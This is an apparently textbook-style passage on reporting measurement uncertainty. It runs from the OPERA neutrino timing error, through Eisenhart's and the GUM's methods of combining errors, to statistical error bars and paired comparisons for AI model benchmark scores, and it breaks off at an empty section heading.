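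The report comes close to what Feynman asked for. Its error budget lists 12 sources of systematic error. The smallest, 0.2 nanoseconds, comes from not knowing where in the beam line each neutrino formed, and the largest, 5.0 nanoseconds, comes from the device that timed the protons at CERN. Germany's national metrology institute had checked the synchronisation of the clocks at the two sites. The analysts worked blind, using out-of-date settings from 2006 that gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. They put in the current values only after every calibration was complete. This correction removed 987.8 nanoseconds and left an early arrival of 60.7 nanoseconds. They also compared neutrinos that arrived by day and by night, and found a difference of 17.1 ± 15.5 nanoseconds, which could easily be chance. The researchers declined to interpret the result and said they would keep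 looking for unknown systematic effects.

Within months the collaboration found the fault. An 8.3-kilometre optical fibre carried the time signal from the surface down to the detector's clock, and the fibre's connector was not properly attached. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A smaller error in the clock's frequency had partly offset the delay. In the error budget, the fibre had an uncertainty of 1.0 nanosecond.

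The checks missed the fault for different reasons. Blinding stops analysts from steering the analysis towards a particular answer, but the delay was already in the data. Comparing day with night would have revealed an intermittent fault, but this one was present at both times. The collaboration had calibrated the fibre by two methods, which agreed on a delay of 40,996 nanoseconds, but a calibration is valid only while the apparatus is unchanged. Adam and colleagues reported measuring a similar delay at CERN three times in two years, with results that agreed within 2 nanoseconds, but they gave no date for the fibre calibration and did not mention repeating it. A careful reader could have asked when they last measured the fibre's delay.

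No reader found the loose connector, which would have been hard to find from outside. But the report was detailed enough for other physicists to test the rest of the argument. The protons left CERN in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, so nobody could tell which moment of the pulse had produced a given neutrino. The collaboration had to compare the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011), written by outside physicists, examined this statistical step. That autumn, the collaboration tested the step with a special beam of bunches only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that each neutrino could have come from only one bunch. The 20 neutrinos they detected also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This showed that the statistics were sound, but it couldn't reveal the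 loose connector, because the test relied on the same fibre and clock.

A separate detector in the same underground laboratory provided a more independent check. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that they arrived when light would have. Because the error budget treated each link separately, the OPERA collaboration could correct its faulty link and keep three years of data. In the revised report, the neutrinos arrive 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. The fibre's uncertainty rose from 1.0 to 3.7 nanoseconds.

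### How often stated uncertainties are too small

Errors far larger than the stated uncertainty are common, though few get as much publicity as OPERA's. W. J. Youden, a statistician at the National Bureau of Standards, looked at 15 successive measurements of the astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. According to Stigler, none fell within the range of possible values reported with the previous one. Measurements of the speed of light were not much better.

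In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), Youden reported that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. He wrote that these stated errors had little to do with the real ones. They often came from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, so they covered only random error.

Some authors allow for systematic error but make the allowance too small. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the uncertainties reported for historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants consistently underestimated the actual errors. They argue that estimating systematic error always involves some personal judgement, and they compare the pattern with the overconfidence psychologists find in other judgements. When people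 are asked for a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20 to 45% of the time.

Bailey's study is much larger. It covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each of which had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey paired every measurement $x_i$ with every other measurement of the same quantity and divided the difference by the combined uncertainty of the two:

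$$z = \frac{|x_i - x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the stated uncertainties, converted to standard errors where necessary. If these uncertainties were correct and the errors were normally distributed, $z$ would exceed 2 in about one pair in 20 and almost never exceed 5.

| Measurements | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 3 | $z$ above 5 | Value of $z$ that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
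| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The bottom row predicts about six disagreements above 5 in every ten million pairs. The actual rate was about one in eight in comparisons where laboratories each measure the same material without knowing the expected answer.

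The problem comes from a minority of results that are badly wrong, so multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same factor would not solve it. In particle physics, 41% of pairs of results differ by more than one combined uncertainty, compared with the 32% predicted by the normal distribution, so the typical stated uncertainty is only a little too small. Even if every stated uncertainty were doubled, about 0.4% of pairs would still differ by more than five of the doubled combined uncertainties, which is thousands of times the expected rate.

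Measurements of the fundamental constants show some of the worst disagreements, despite the constants' importance. That part of the study includes only seven constants, however, and Newton's gravitational constant, which is very hard to measure, accounts for some of the excess. Experience helps in some fields. The six national laboratories that reported the most measurements had far fewer extreme disagreements than other laboratories when they compared physical standards such as mass and length, but they did little better in chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon.

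Not every disagreement in Bailey's data is a measurement error. The largest inconsistency among the medical studies concerns fever after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, probably because the studies covered different populations and defined minor side effects differently, so the researchers may have measured different things correctly. But comparing pairs of results can't detect an error that all the laboratories share, so the true errors may be larger than the disagreements suggest. Bailey thinks fully independent measurements would disagree more.

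### The errors that nobody can list

One objection to Feynman's standard is that experimenters can't report errors they don't know about, and those are the most damaging. Lindstrom (2017), in *Believable Statements of Uncertainty*, repeats a remark by the chemist Lloyd Currie that any measurement has more variables than we know. Bailey gives an example from LEP, a particle collider at CERN. For its first five years, nobody at LEP considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle. Then better monitoring revealed unexpected variations in the collider's magnets. After a long investigation, physicists traced them to electric current that leaked from the railway lines and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe.

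No report could have listed the trains, as the objection says. Feynman asked authors only for what they think might be wrong, but a report can also list what they checked and what they did not, which shows readers where an unknown error could be. The LEP physicists could have stated how often they monitored the magnetic field without knowing what might disturb it. The OPERA team could have stated when they last measured the delay in the fibre without suspecting the connector. The engineer can write, "We checked the gauge against a 10 mm reference rod in March. We have not checked it since, or at any other width, and we did not record the temperature."

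A list of everything that hasn't been checked could go on forever. A workable rule is to follow the measurement from the object to the final number and state how and when someone last checked each step. OPERA's error budget already included most of this, but not the dates of the checks.

Authors could instead enlarge their stated uncertainty to cover whatever they have missed. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether scientists should favour safety over precision in this way. But to cover the loose connector, OPERA would have needed an allowance of about 73 nanoseconds, more than the whole effect, and the larger figure would not have led anyone to check the fibre. It is better for authors to state the uncertainty they can justify and list their checks, and for readers to make their own allowance based on the field's track record. By Bailey's figures, a reader who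 wants to be wrong only one time in 20 should not treat two particle physics results as unusually far apart until they differ by 3.7 times their combined uncertainty, instead of the textbook 1.96.

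## One combined uncertainty or separate figures for each kind of error

Once experimenters have estimated the random error and set limits on the systematic error, they can report the two separately or combine them. The current international standard is to convert both to the same kind of figure and combine them. In *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, Colclough (1987) called separate reporting the "orthodox theory" and assessed the justifications for each approach. According to NIST, he criticised both.

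The choice can change the published uncertainty considerably. Suppose a measured speed has a standard error of 1.5 kilometres per second and a systematic error of at most 0.7. Eisenhart's rule gives an overall uncertainty of 5.2, while the international method usually gives 3.1.

### Eisenhart's two figures

Eisenhart wanted separate figures for random and systematic errors because the two have different consequences for people who use a result. Under his 1968 rules, what an author should report depends on which error is negligible for the result's likely uses.

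| Random error | Systematic error | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Negligible | The value, rounded suitably, with a statement of how many digits are correct |
| Negligible | Not negligible | Limits on the systematic error, and a statement that the random error is negligible |
| Not negligible | Not negligible | A standard error, and separate limits on the systematic error |
| Not negligible | Negligible | A standard error, and a statement that the systematic error is negligible |

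Authors have to account for both random and systematic error, even when one is too small to matter. If a report gives only a standard error, readers can't tell whether the systematic error is negligible or nobody looked for it. Eisenhart's example of negligible error is a list of wavelengths of mercury light, "correct to eight significant figures". Readers would have assumed that from the digits, but he included the words so that nobody would suspect the author of forgetting to mention a lower accuracy.

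He made an exception for errors in a shared standard. If every laboratory measures voltage against the same national standard, an error in that standard shifts all their results equally. Including this error would make comparisons between the results look less accurate than they are, so authors should normally leave it out and say so.

Eisenhart also allowed an overall figure, provided that the author gives the two separate ones as well. It should be at least the limit on the systematic error plus three standard errors. For the speed, that is

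$$0.7 + 3 \times 1.5 = 5.2$$

His colleague Ku explained that readers can combine separate components into a total but can't recover the components from the total. A systematic error limit of 4.6 and a standard error of 0.2, for example, also give 5.2. Averaging 25 independent measurements made with the same apparatus cuts the standard error to a fifth of its value but leaves the systematic error unchanged. The overall uncertainty then falls from 5.2 to 1.6 in the original example, but only to 4.7 in this one. A reader who has only the 5.2 can't tell whether the extra measurements are worth making.

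### The GUM's combined figure

In 1977, at the request of Ernest Ambler, the director of Eisenhart's bureau, the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked for an agreed way to express uncertainty. Twenty-one national laboratories answered a questionnaire, and almost all wanted a common procedure but disagreed on which one. In 1980 experts from 11 laboratories recommended the method that became the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, which JCGM now publishes. Eisenhart's bureau, by then called NIST, adopted the method in October 1992 (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994, *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*). According to BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, people use it worldwide, from national laboratories to industry.

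Under the GUM, experimenters first correct for every systematic effect they know to be significant, instead of reporting a larger uncertainty. The uncertainty of the correction remains.

Experimenters then express each component as a **standard uncertainty**, which is an uncertainty stated as a standard deviation. In a **Type A** evaluation, they calculate it by statistical analysis of repeated observations. For example, the standard uncertainty of the mean of independent readings is its standard error. In a **Type B** evaluation, they use other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. If a certificate gives the uncertainty of a weight as 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is a third of that, or 80 micrograms.

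Sometimes experimenters know only that an error lies between $-a$ and $+a$. If they have no reason to think any value in that range more likely than another, they use a uniform distribution, whose variance (the square of its standard deviation) is

$$u^2 = \frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,dx = \frac{a^2}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{a}{\sqrt{3}}$$

If values near the middle are more likely, a triangular distribution may be better, and the standard uncertainty is then $a/\sqrt{6}$.

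Type A and Type B are ways of evaluating uncertainty and do not correspond to random and systematic error. If the engineer finds the gauge's correction by measuring a reference rod five times, the evaluation of its uncertainty is Type A, but any error in that correction is systematic for the rods measured afterwards.

The next step is to combine the components. Suppose the result $y$ is a function $f$ of several inputs $x_i$ whose errors are independent. The **combined standard uncertainty**, $u_c$, is then given by

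$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_i c_i^2\,u^2(x_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each $c_i$ is a **sensitivity coefficient**, which is how much the result changes for a small change in that input. If the engineer calculates the cross-section of a round rod as $\pi d^2/4$, the coefficient for the width $d$ is $\pi d/2$, or 15.7 square millimetres per millimetre at a width of 10. A standard uncertainty of 0.09 millimetres in the width therefore becomes 1.4 square millimetres in an area of 78.5. When the errors simply add, every coefficient is 1, and the formula reduces to the **root sum of squares** that *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives as the basis of the GUM:

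$$u_c = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

This formula is wrong if the errors are correlated. The full version has an extra term for each pair of inputs:

$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_i c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to +1. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors connected in series, each calibrated against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Treating their errors as independent gives a combined uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. But if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so their errors add up in full and the correct figure is 1 ohm.

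Authors who want a range that very probably contains the true value multiply $u_c$ by a **coverage factor**, $k$, to get the **expanded uncertainty**, $U = k\,u_c$. If the distribution is close to normal and $u_c$ is well known, $k = 2$ gives a range with about 95% probability and $k = 3$ about 99%. Authors must state $k$ so that readers can divide $U$ by it to recover $u_c$.

### What 5.2 and 3.1 mean

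For the speed, the GUM calculation is

$$u_c = \sqrt{1.5^2 + \left(\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{3}}\right)^2} = \sqrt{2.25 + 0.16} = 1.55, \qquad U = 2 \times 1.55 = 3.1$$

Eisenhart's 5.2 is close to a worst case, because it allows for a systematic error at its limit and a random error of three standard errors in the same direction. If the systematic error is within its limit and the random error is normally distributed, the total error will exceed 5.2 at most about once in 700 measurements.

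The GUM's figure of 3.1 is the half-width of a range that contains the true speed with about 95% probability, given what the experimenters know. JCGM does not call this range a confidence interval, because part of it comes from an assumed distribution instead of repeated observations. If someone repeated the measurement many times with the same apparatus, the systematic error would stay the same, and the range would contain the true speed about 96% of the time if that error were zero and about 94% if it were 0.7.

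Most of the gap between 5.2 and 3.1 comes from the multiplier. With $k = 3$ the GUM method gives 4.7, so the way of combining the errors adds only 0.5 to the gap. Readers who compare uncertainties from two fields should check the multipliers before concluding that researchers in one field are more careful.

The GUM figure is sometimes larger than Eisenhart's. With a standard error of 0.1 and a limit of 3 on the systematic error, Eisenhart's rule gives 3.3 and the GUM gives 3.5 at $k = 2$. The GUM range extends several standard errors beyond that limit, so its coverage probability is almost 100% rather than the usual 95%. The 95% figure assumes a roughly normal distribution, but here a uniform distribution dominates the total.

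### Can a fixed error have a probability?

The orthodox objection to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) is that a systematic error doesn't vary. If probability means how often something happens in a long series of repetitions, a fixed offset has no standard deviation to combine with the standard error. *Cosmographic Hubble fits to the supernova data*, a 2008 cosmology paper, says that on the orthodox view there is no justification for combining systematic and statistical uncertainties by root sum of squares, although it calls separating them "now deprecated".

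JCGM answers that probability can also measure how strongly someone believes something. A person equally willing to bet for or against an event, for the same prize, gives it a probability of one half, even if it can happen only once. Experimenters who set limits on an offset already make this kind of judgement. *Bayesian reasoning versus conventional statistics in High Energy Physics* welcomes the GUM's recognition that every contribution to uncertainty is probabilistic.

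A Type B evaluation based on a good calibration certificate may well be more reliable than statistics from a few readings. With five readings, the estimated standard error is itself uncertain by about 36%, and with ten by 24%. The shape of the assumed distribution often matters little. If the engineer replaced the uniform distribution for the 0.7 limit with a triangular one, the combined uncertainty of the speed would fall only from 1.55 to 1.53. Setting the limit too narrow is a more serious problem, but it makes Eisenhart's figure too small as well.

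The GUM has a clearer advantage when there are many systematic errors. If five independent errors each have a limit of 0.7, adding the limits gives 3.5, but the total can be that large only if all five errors are at their limits in the same direction. The GUM gives a combined standard uncertainty of 0.90, or 1.8 at $k = 2$. JCGM warns that overstating uncertainty may also lead people to buy more expensive instruments than they need or throw away good products. A standard uncertainty, unlike a worst-case limit, also fits directly into the formula when scientists use other people's results in their own calculations.

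### The 1980 postscript

In July 1980, a few months before the international experts met, Eisenhart and Collé wrote the postscript to the earlier papers by Eisenhart and Ku. They accepted that many users need a single figure and that the person who made the measurement is best placed to calculate it. Large compilations of results can't include every detail either. But they found no method of combining errors that was clearly superior. The rules in the 1968 paper and the postscript give very different results for the speed:

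| Rule | Overall uncertainty (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Systematic limit plus three standard errors | 5.2 |
| Root sum of squares, with the limit divided by √3, times 3 | 4.7 |
| Root sum of squares, with the limit divided by √3, times 2 | 3.1 |
| Systematic limit plus one standard error | 2.2 |
| Root sum of squares, with the limit left as it is | 1.7 |

The second and third rules use the same calculation as the GUM does for a uniform distribution. Eisenhart and Collé advised against them when one systematic component is much larger than the others, and preferred to keep that component separate and add it in full. This avoids the misleading 95% in the example with a limit of 3.

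They also insisted that authors who give an overall figure explain how they combined the components. For results of primary importance, they still wanted a complete account of every component.

### What an error budget settles

Both sides therefore ask for an **error budget**, a table that lists each source of error with its estimated size. JCGM suggests that authors ask themselves whether someone could update their result if new information became available. Suppose that the engineer has measured a rod five times and corrected the gauge with five readings of a reference rod. The budget might be as follows, with an extra digit to limit rounding errors:

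| Source of error | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (mm) | Same error for every rod? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the five readings | Type A, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.095 | No |
| Scatter in finding the gauge's correction | Type A, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.095 | Yes |
| Width of the reference rod, certified to ±0.02 | Type B, uniform | 0.012 | Yes |
| Temperature, within 5 °C of the reference temperature | Type B, uniform | Negligible (below 0.001) | Partly |
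| Combined | | 0.135 | |

A coverage factor of 2 would be too small here, because the two main components come from only five readings each. Taylor and Kuyatt give a formula for the effective degrees of freedom of a combined uncertainty:

$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{u_c^4}{\sum_i u_i^4/\nu_i}$$

In this formula, $u_i$ is each component's contribution to the result and $\nu_i$ is its degrees of freedom. For the rod, the formula gives about 8 degrees of freedom, and the 95% factor from Student's $t$ is then 2.3. The expanded uncertainty is 2.3 × 0.135, or 0.31 millimetres.

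The budget answers Ku's objection, because readers can calculate whichever total they prefer. They can also leave out components that don't affect their question. For example, if they compare two rods measured with the same gauge, the error in the correction cancels. *Practical Statistics* (2017) gives a similar example of gravity measured at one place, several years apart. The correction to sea level may be quite uncertain, but it is the same both times, so it doesn't affect the difference.

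The last column is essential for this, and the Type A and Type B labels can't replace it. The first two rows are both Type A, but only the first error shrinks when the engineer averages many rods. In its 1992 policy, NIST asked authors to label the components by type. JCGM also asks for the correlations between inputs, which contain the information the labels omit, but a plain statement of which errors are shared is easier to use. Eisenhart's distinction is still more helpful to readers here than the type labels.

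Even with an uncertainty budget, authors must still choose which figure to put in the abstract, where many readers stop. Particle physicists often give the statistical and systematic uncertainties separately there and put the full list in a table. A budget also can't include a figure for an effect that nobody knows how to estimate. For that case, Kandil (2000), in *Guidelines for reporting uncertainty*, recommends giving the expanded uncertainty with the words "but excluding the effects of", followed by the name of the effect.

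### One journal's compromise

The *Journal of Fluids Engineering* asks for both separate and combined figures. Under ASME's *Policy on Reporting Uncertainties in Experimental Measurements & Results*, authors report a precision limit $P$ for random error, a bias limit $B$ for systematic error, and their combination, all at 95% confidence:

$$U = \sqrt{B^2 + P^2}$$

For the speed, $P$ is about 3.0. If the experimenters take 0.7 as their 95% limit for the bias, the total, $U$, is 3.1. This is nearly the same total as under the GUM, but readers can also see that almost all of it comes from random error, which more measurements would reduce. The policy uses Eisenhart's two categories but the GUM's view of probability, since experimenters must state how confident they are about a fixed error.

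Authors must also describe their method of analysis or cite a reference for it, and show uncertainties for all the data they report. A general discussion of possible errors isn't enough. The policy prefers but doesn't require separate limits for each measured variable, which can matter a great deal. In ASME's example, engineers calculate the friction in a pipe from the difference between two pressures. A constant offset cancels if they measure both pressures with the same sensor, but it may not if they use two separately calibrated sensors. Readers can't tell from the three required figures alone whether the engineers used one sensor or two.

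## Sources of variance in a test of an AI model

The rod's error budget marks which errors all rods share, because averaging over more rods does not reduce those errors. A report of an AI test score needs to separate sources of variation in the same way. The score varies partly because items differ in difficulty, so a different set of items would have given a different score, and partly because the same model can pass an item on one trial and fail it on the next. Running the same items again reduces only the second kind of variation.

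*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the main formulas for both kinds. Other researchers have since tested them on real results, found where they fail and extended them.

### The two parts of the variance

Suppose a developer runs a model five times through a test of 100 items, and the model passes 70% of the 500 trials. The items come from a large pool. The model always passes 58% of the items in the pool, always fails 18%, and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 24% on any run. Assume the 100 items have the same mix.

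Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model passes item $i$ on a single trial, and let $\mu = 0.70$ be the average of these probabilities over the pool. The **between-item variance** is the variance of $p_i$ from item to item:

$$\sigma_b^2 = 0.58(1-0.7)^2 + 0.18(0-0.7)^2 + 0.24(0.5-0.7)^2 = 0.15$$

The **within-item variance** is the average variance of a single trial on a given item. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, that variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0 for the items with a certain result and 0.25 for the coin-toss items:

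$$\sigma_w^2 = 0.24 \times 0.25 = 0.06$$

The two parts add up to 0.21, which equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of one trial on one random item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the part from the choice of items **data noise** and the part from the model's varying answers **prediction noise**.

To get the variance of the whole score, start with one item. Its average result over $R$ trials, $\bar{y}_i$, differs from $\mu$ for two reasons:

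$$\bar{y}_i - \mu = (p_i - \mu) + (\bar{y}_i - p_i)$$

The first bracket is how much easier or harder the item is than average, and its variance is $\sigma_b^2$. The second is luck on the $R$ trials, and its variance is $\sigma_w^2/R$. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over $N$ independent items then divides the sum by $N$:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R}{N} = \frac{0.15 + 0.06/5}{100} = 0.00162$$

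The square root is 0.040, so the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. This is the right figure for someone who wants to know how the model would do on the whole pool. For someone who cares only about these 100 items, their difficulty isn't a source of error, because no other items count. Only the luck remains:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR} = \frac{0.06}{500} = 0.00012$$

That gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

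The developer might also mistakenly apply the usual formula for a proportion to all 500 results, 70% of which are passes, and get a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or 2.0 points.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole pool | 4.0 | 62% to 78% |
| Score on these 100 items | 1.1 | 68% to 72% |
| All 500 trials treated as independent | 2.0 | 66% to 74% |

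The interval in the third row, 66% to 74%, is wrong for both the whole pool and the fixed set of 100 items. It would be right for the pool if the developer had tried 500 different items once each, but five trials on one item give much less information about the pool than one trial on each of five items. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value for the pool only about 68% of the time. For the fixed set, the interval is nearly twice as wide as it needs to be.

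The same mistake has about the same effect on real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode. For a typical model, treating the 495 trials as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. When the researchers allowed for the grouping of trials by problem, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking at the 95% level. About 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, much as in the worked example.

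Developers can calculate the first standard error without separating the two variances. They average each item's five results, take the standard deviation of the 100 averages, and divide by $\sqrt{100}$. To calculate the second, they need the within-item variance, which they can estimate only from repeated trials. If the model passes an item three times out of five, the estimate for that item is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 5/4 = 0.30$. Multiplying by 5/4 is equivalent to dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when calculating the variance.

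Miller warns against making a model's answers more consistent by lowering its **temperature**, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, each coin-toss item in the example would come out the same way every time. If half of them always passed and half always failed, the within-item variance would fall to zero, but the between-item variance would rise to 0.21. The standard error for the pool would rise from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's expected score, so the developer would be measuring something else.

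### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, defines terms for the first two rows of the table. **Benchmark accuracy** is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and **generalized accuracy** is its performance on all the potential items similar to those in the test. The best estimate of both is often the same number, 70% in the example, but the uncertainty is very different.

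According to NIST, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST analyzed results from 22 models on three tests, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The most common calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

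NIST leaves the choice between them to the evaluator, but Wang thinks benchmark accuracy is the right target only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. In most other cases, people use a test to learn about an ability, so they need to account for data noise as well. This is true even for a model that never changes its answers. Suppose two such models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Running the test again would not change either score, but each could easily have been five points higher or lower with another 100 questions.

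Wang criticises the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, because they include only prediction noise. Such intervals are valid for benchmark accuracy as NIST defines it. They mislead only if readers take them to cover other tasks, as readers probably will unless told otherwise.

### Items that come in groups

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related items. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage. If the model misunderstands the passage, it may get most of them wrong, so the 16 results contain less information than results from 16 questions on different passages.

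Miller's remedy is the **clustered standard error**, which social scientists already used. For each group $g$, add up how far its items' scores lie from the overall average, counting those below it as negative, and call the total $D_g$. With $N$ items in all,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2}$$

If items in a group tend to be above or below average together, their distances from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If every group has only one item, the formula gives practically the ordinary standard error. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the ordinary formula gave. On a maths test that asks each question in several languages, the standard error was nearly double the ordinary one.

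When all groups have the same number of items, $m$, a simpler formula shows what is happening. Grouping multiplies the variance by the **design effect**,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose that the 100 items in the worked example are five questions on each of 20 documents, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the standard error for generalized accuracy rises from 4.0 points to 6.0. The standard error for benchmark accuracy stays at 1.1, because the documents are then as fixed as the questions.

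The design effect also explains the mistake with the 500 trials. The five trials on each item form a group with a correlation of $0.15/0.21 = 0.71$, which gives a design effect of 3.9. The standard error of 2.0 points is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{3.9}$, or almost 2.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups, which is when they matter most. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling in each of its templates many times. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much one model's score changed between draws.

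| Where the 100 problems came from | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The last column uses a bootstrap that treats each template as a unit, much as clustered standard errors do. It helps a great deal but still falls short with ten templates, which are too few to show how much templates vary. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, intervals from the same method contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two software projects. They never did when all the tasks came from one project, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ.

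Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results on similar items and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the average score of a single attempt, this brought coverage back to 93–98%. The correlation was about 0.74 for the maths templates but only 0.04 for the software projects, so authors can't use a figure from an unrelated test. Miller suggests that they report the number of groups next to the number of items.

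### Comparing two models on the same items

Related items make a score less certain, but when two models take the same items, the relation between their results makes the comparison more certain. Consider again the two models that got 830 and 870 items right out of 1,000. When they answered different items, the gap of 4 points was 2.5 times its standard error. Now suppose that they answered the same 1,000 items, with these results:

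| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model passes** | 810 | 20 |
| **First model fails** | 60 | 110 |

The models agree on 920 items, which therefore don't help to show which model is better. They disagree on 80, and 60 of those favour the second model. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 80 tosses of a coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80}$, so the observed difference is

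$$\frac{60 - 20}{\sqrt{60 + 20}} = 4.5$$

standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 100,000 comparisons, instead of once in 80. Wang shows that this calculation, the sign test, gives nearly the same answer as calculating the standard error of the item-by-item differences directly. That standard error is 0.89 points instead of 1.59, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points instead of 0.9 to 7.1.

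Readers can't do this calculation from the totals. If 140 items had favoured the second model and 100 the first, the totals would still be 870 and 830, but the gap would be only 2.6 standard errors. Authors therefore need to publish the two counts of disagreements, the results for each item, or the correlation $r$ between the models' scores, which readers can put into Miller's formula:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

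Here $r$ is 0.70. Miller calls the gain in precision "free", since it needs no extra trials.

Pairing also changes which kind of noise matters more. Suppose a second model takes the 100-item test, with the same between-item and within-item variances as the first, and the two models' pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.7 across items. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. The random variation between trials of the same item doesn't cancel, because the two models' trials are independent.

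| Variance for one trial per item | One model's score | Difference between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| Prediction noise | 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Prediction noise is usually smaller than data noise in a single model's score but larger in the difference between two models' scores. Wang found this pattern in most of more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. Repeated runs therefore help more with comparisons than with single scores. One exception is CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2, although prediction noise was larger at 0.8.

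The totals in the two columns match because the example's correlation was chosen to fit a rule of thumb. Wang found that, for many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score when each item has one trial. Readers can use this rule when a report gives only separate scores, but it does not replace the item-level results.

With five runs each, the difference between the two models on the 100-item test has a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.12/5)/100}$, or 3.4 points. A 4-point lead for the second model is 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. For benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on these 100 items, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the same lead is 2.6 standard errors. The second model is probably better on these items, but the test doesn't show that it is better on similar ones.

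### How many items a comparison needs

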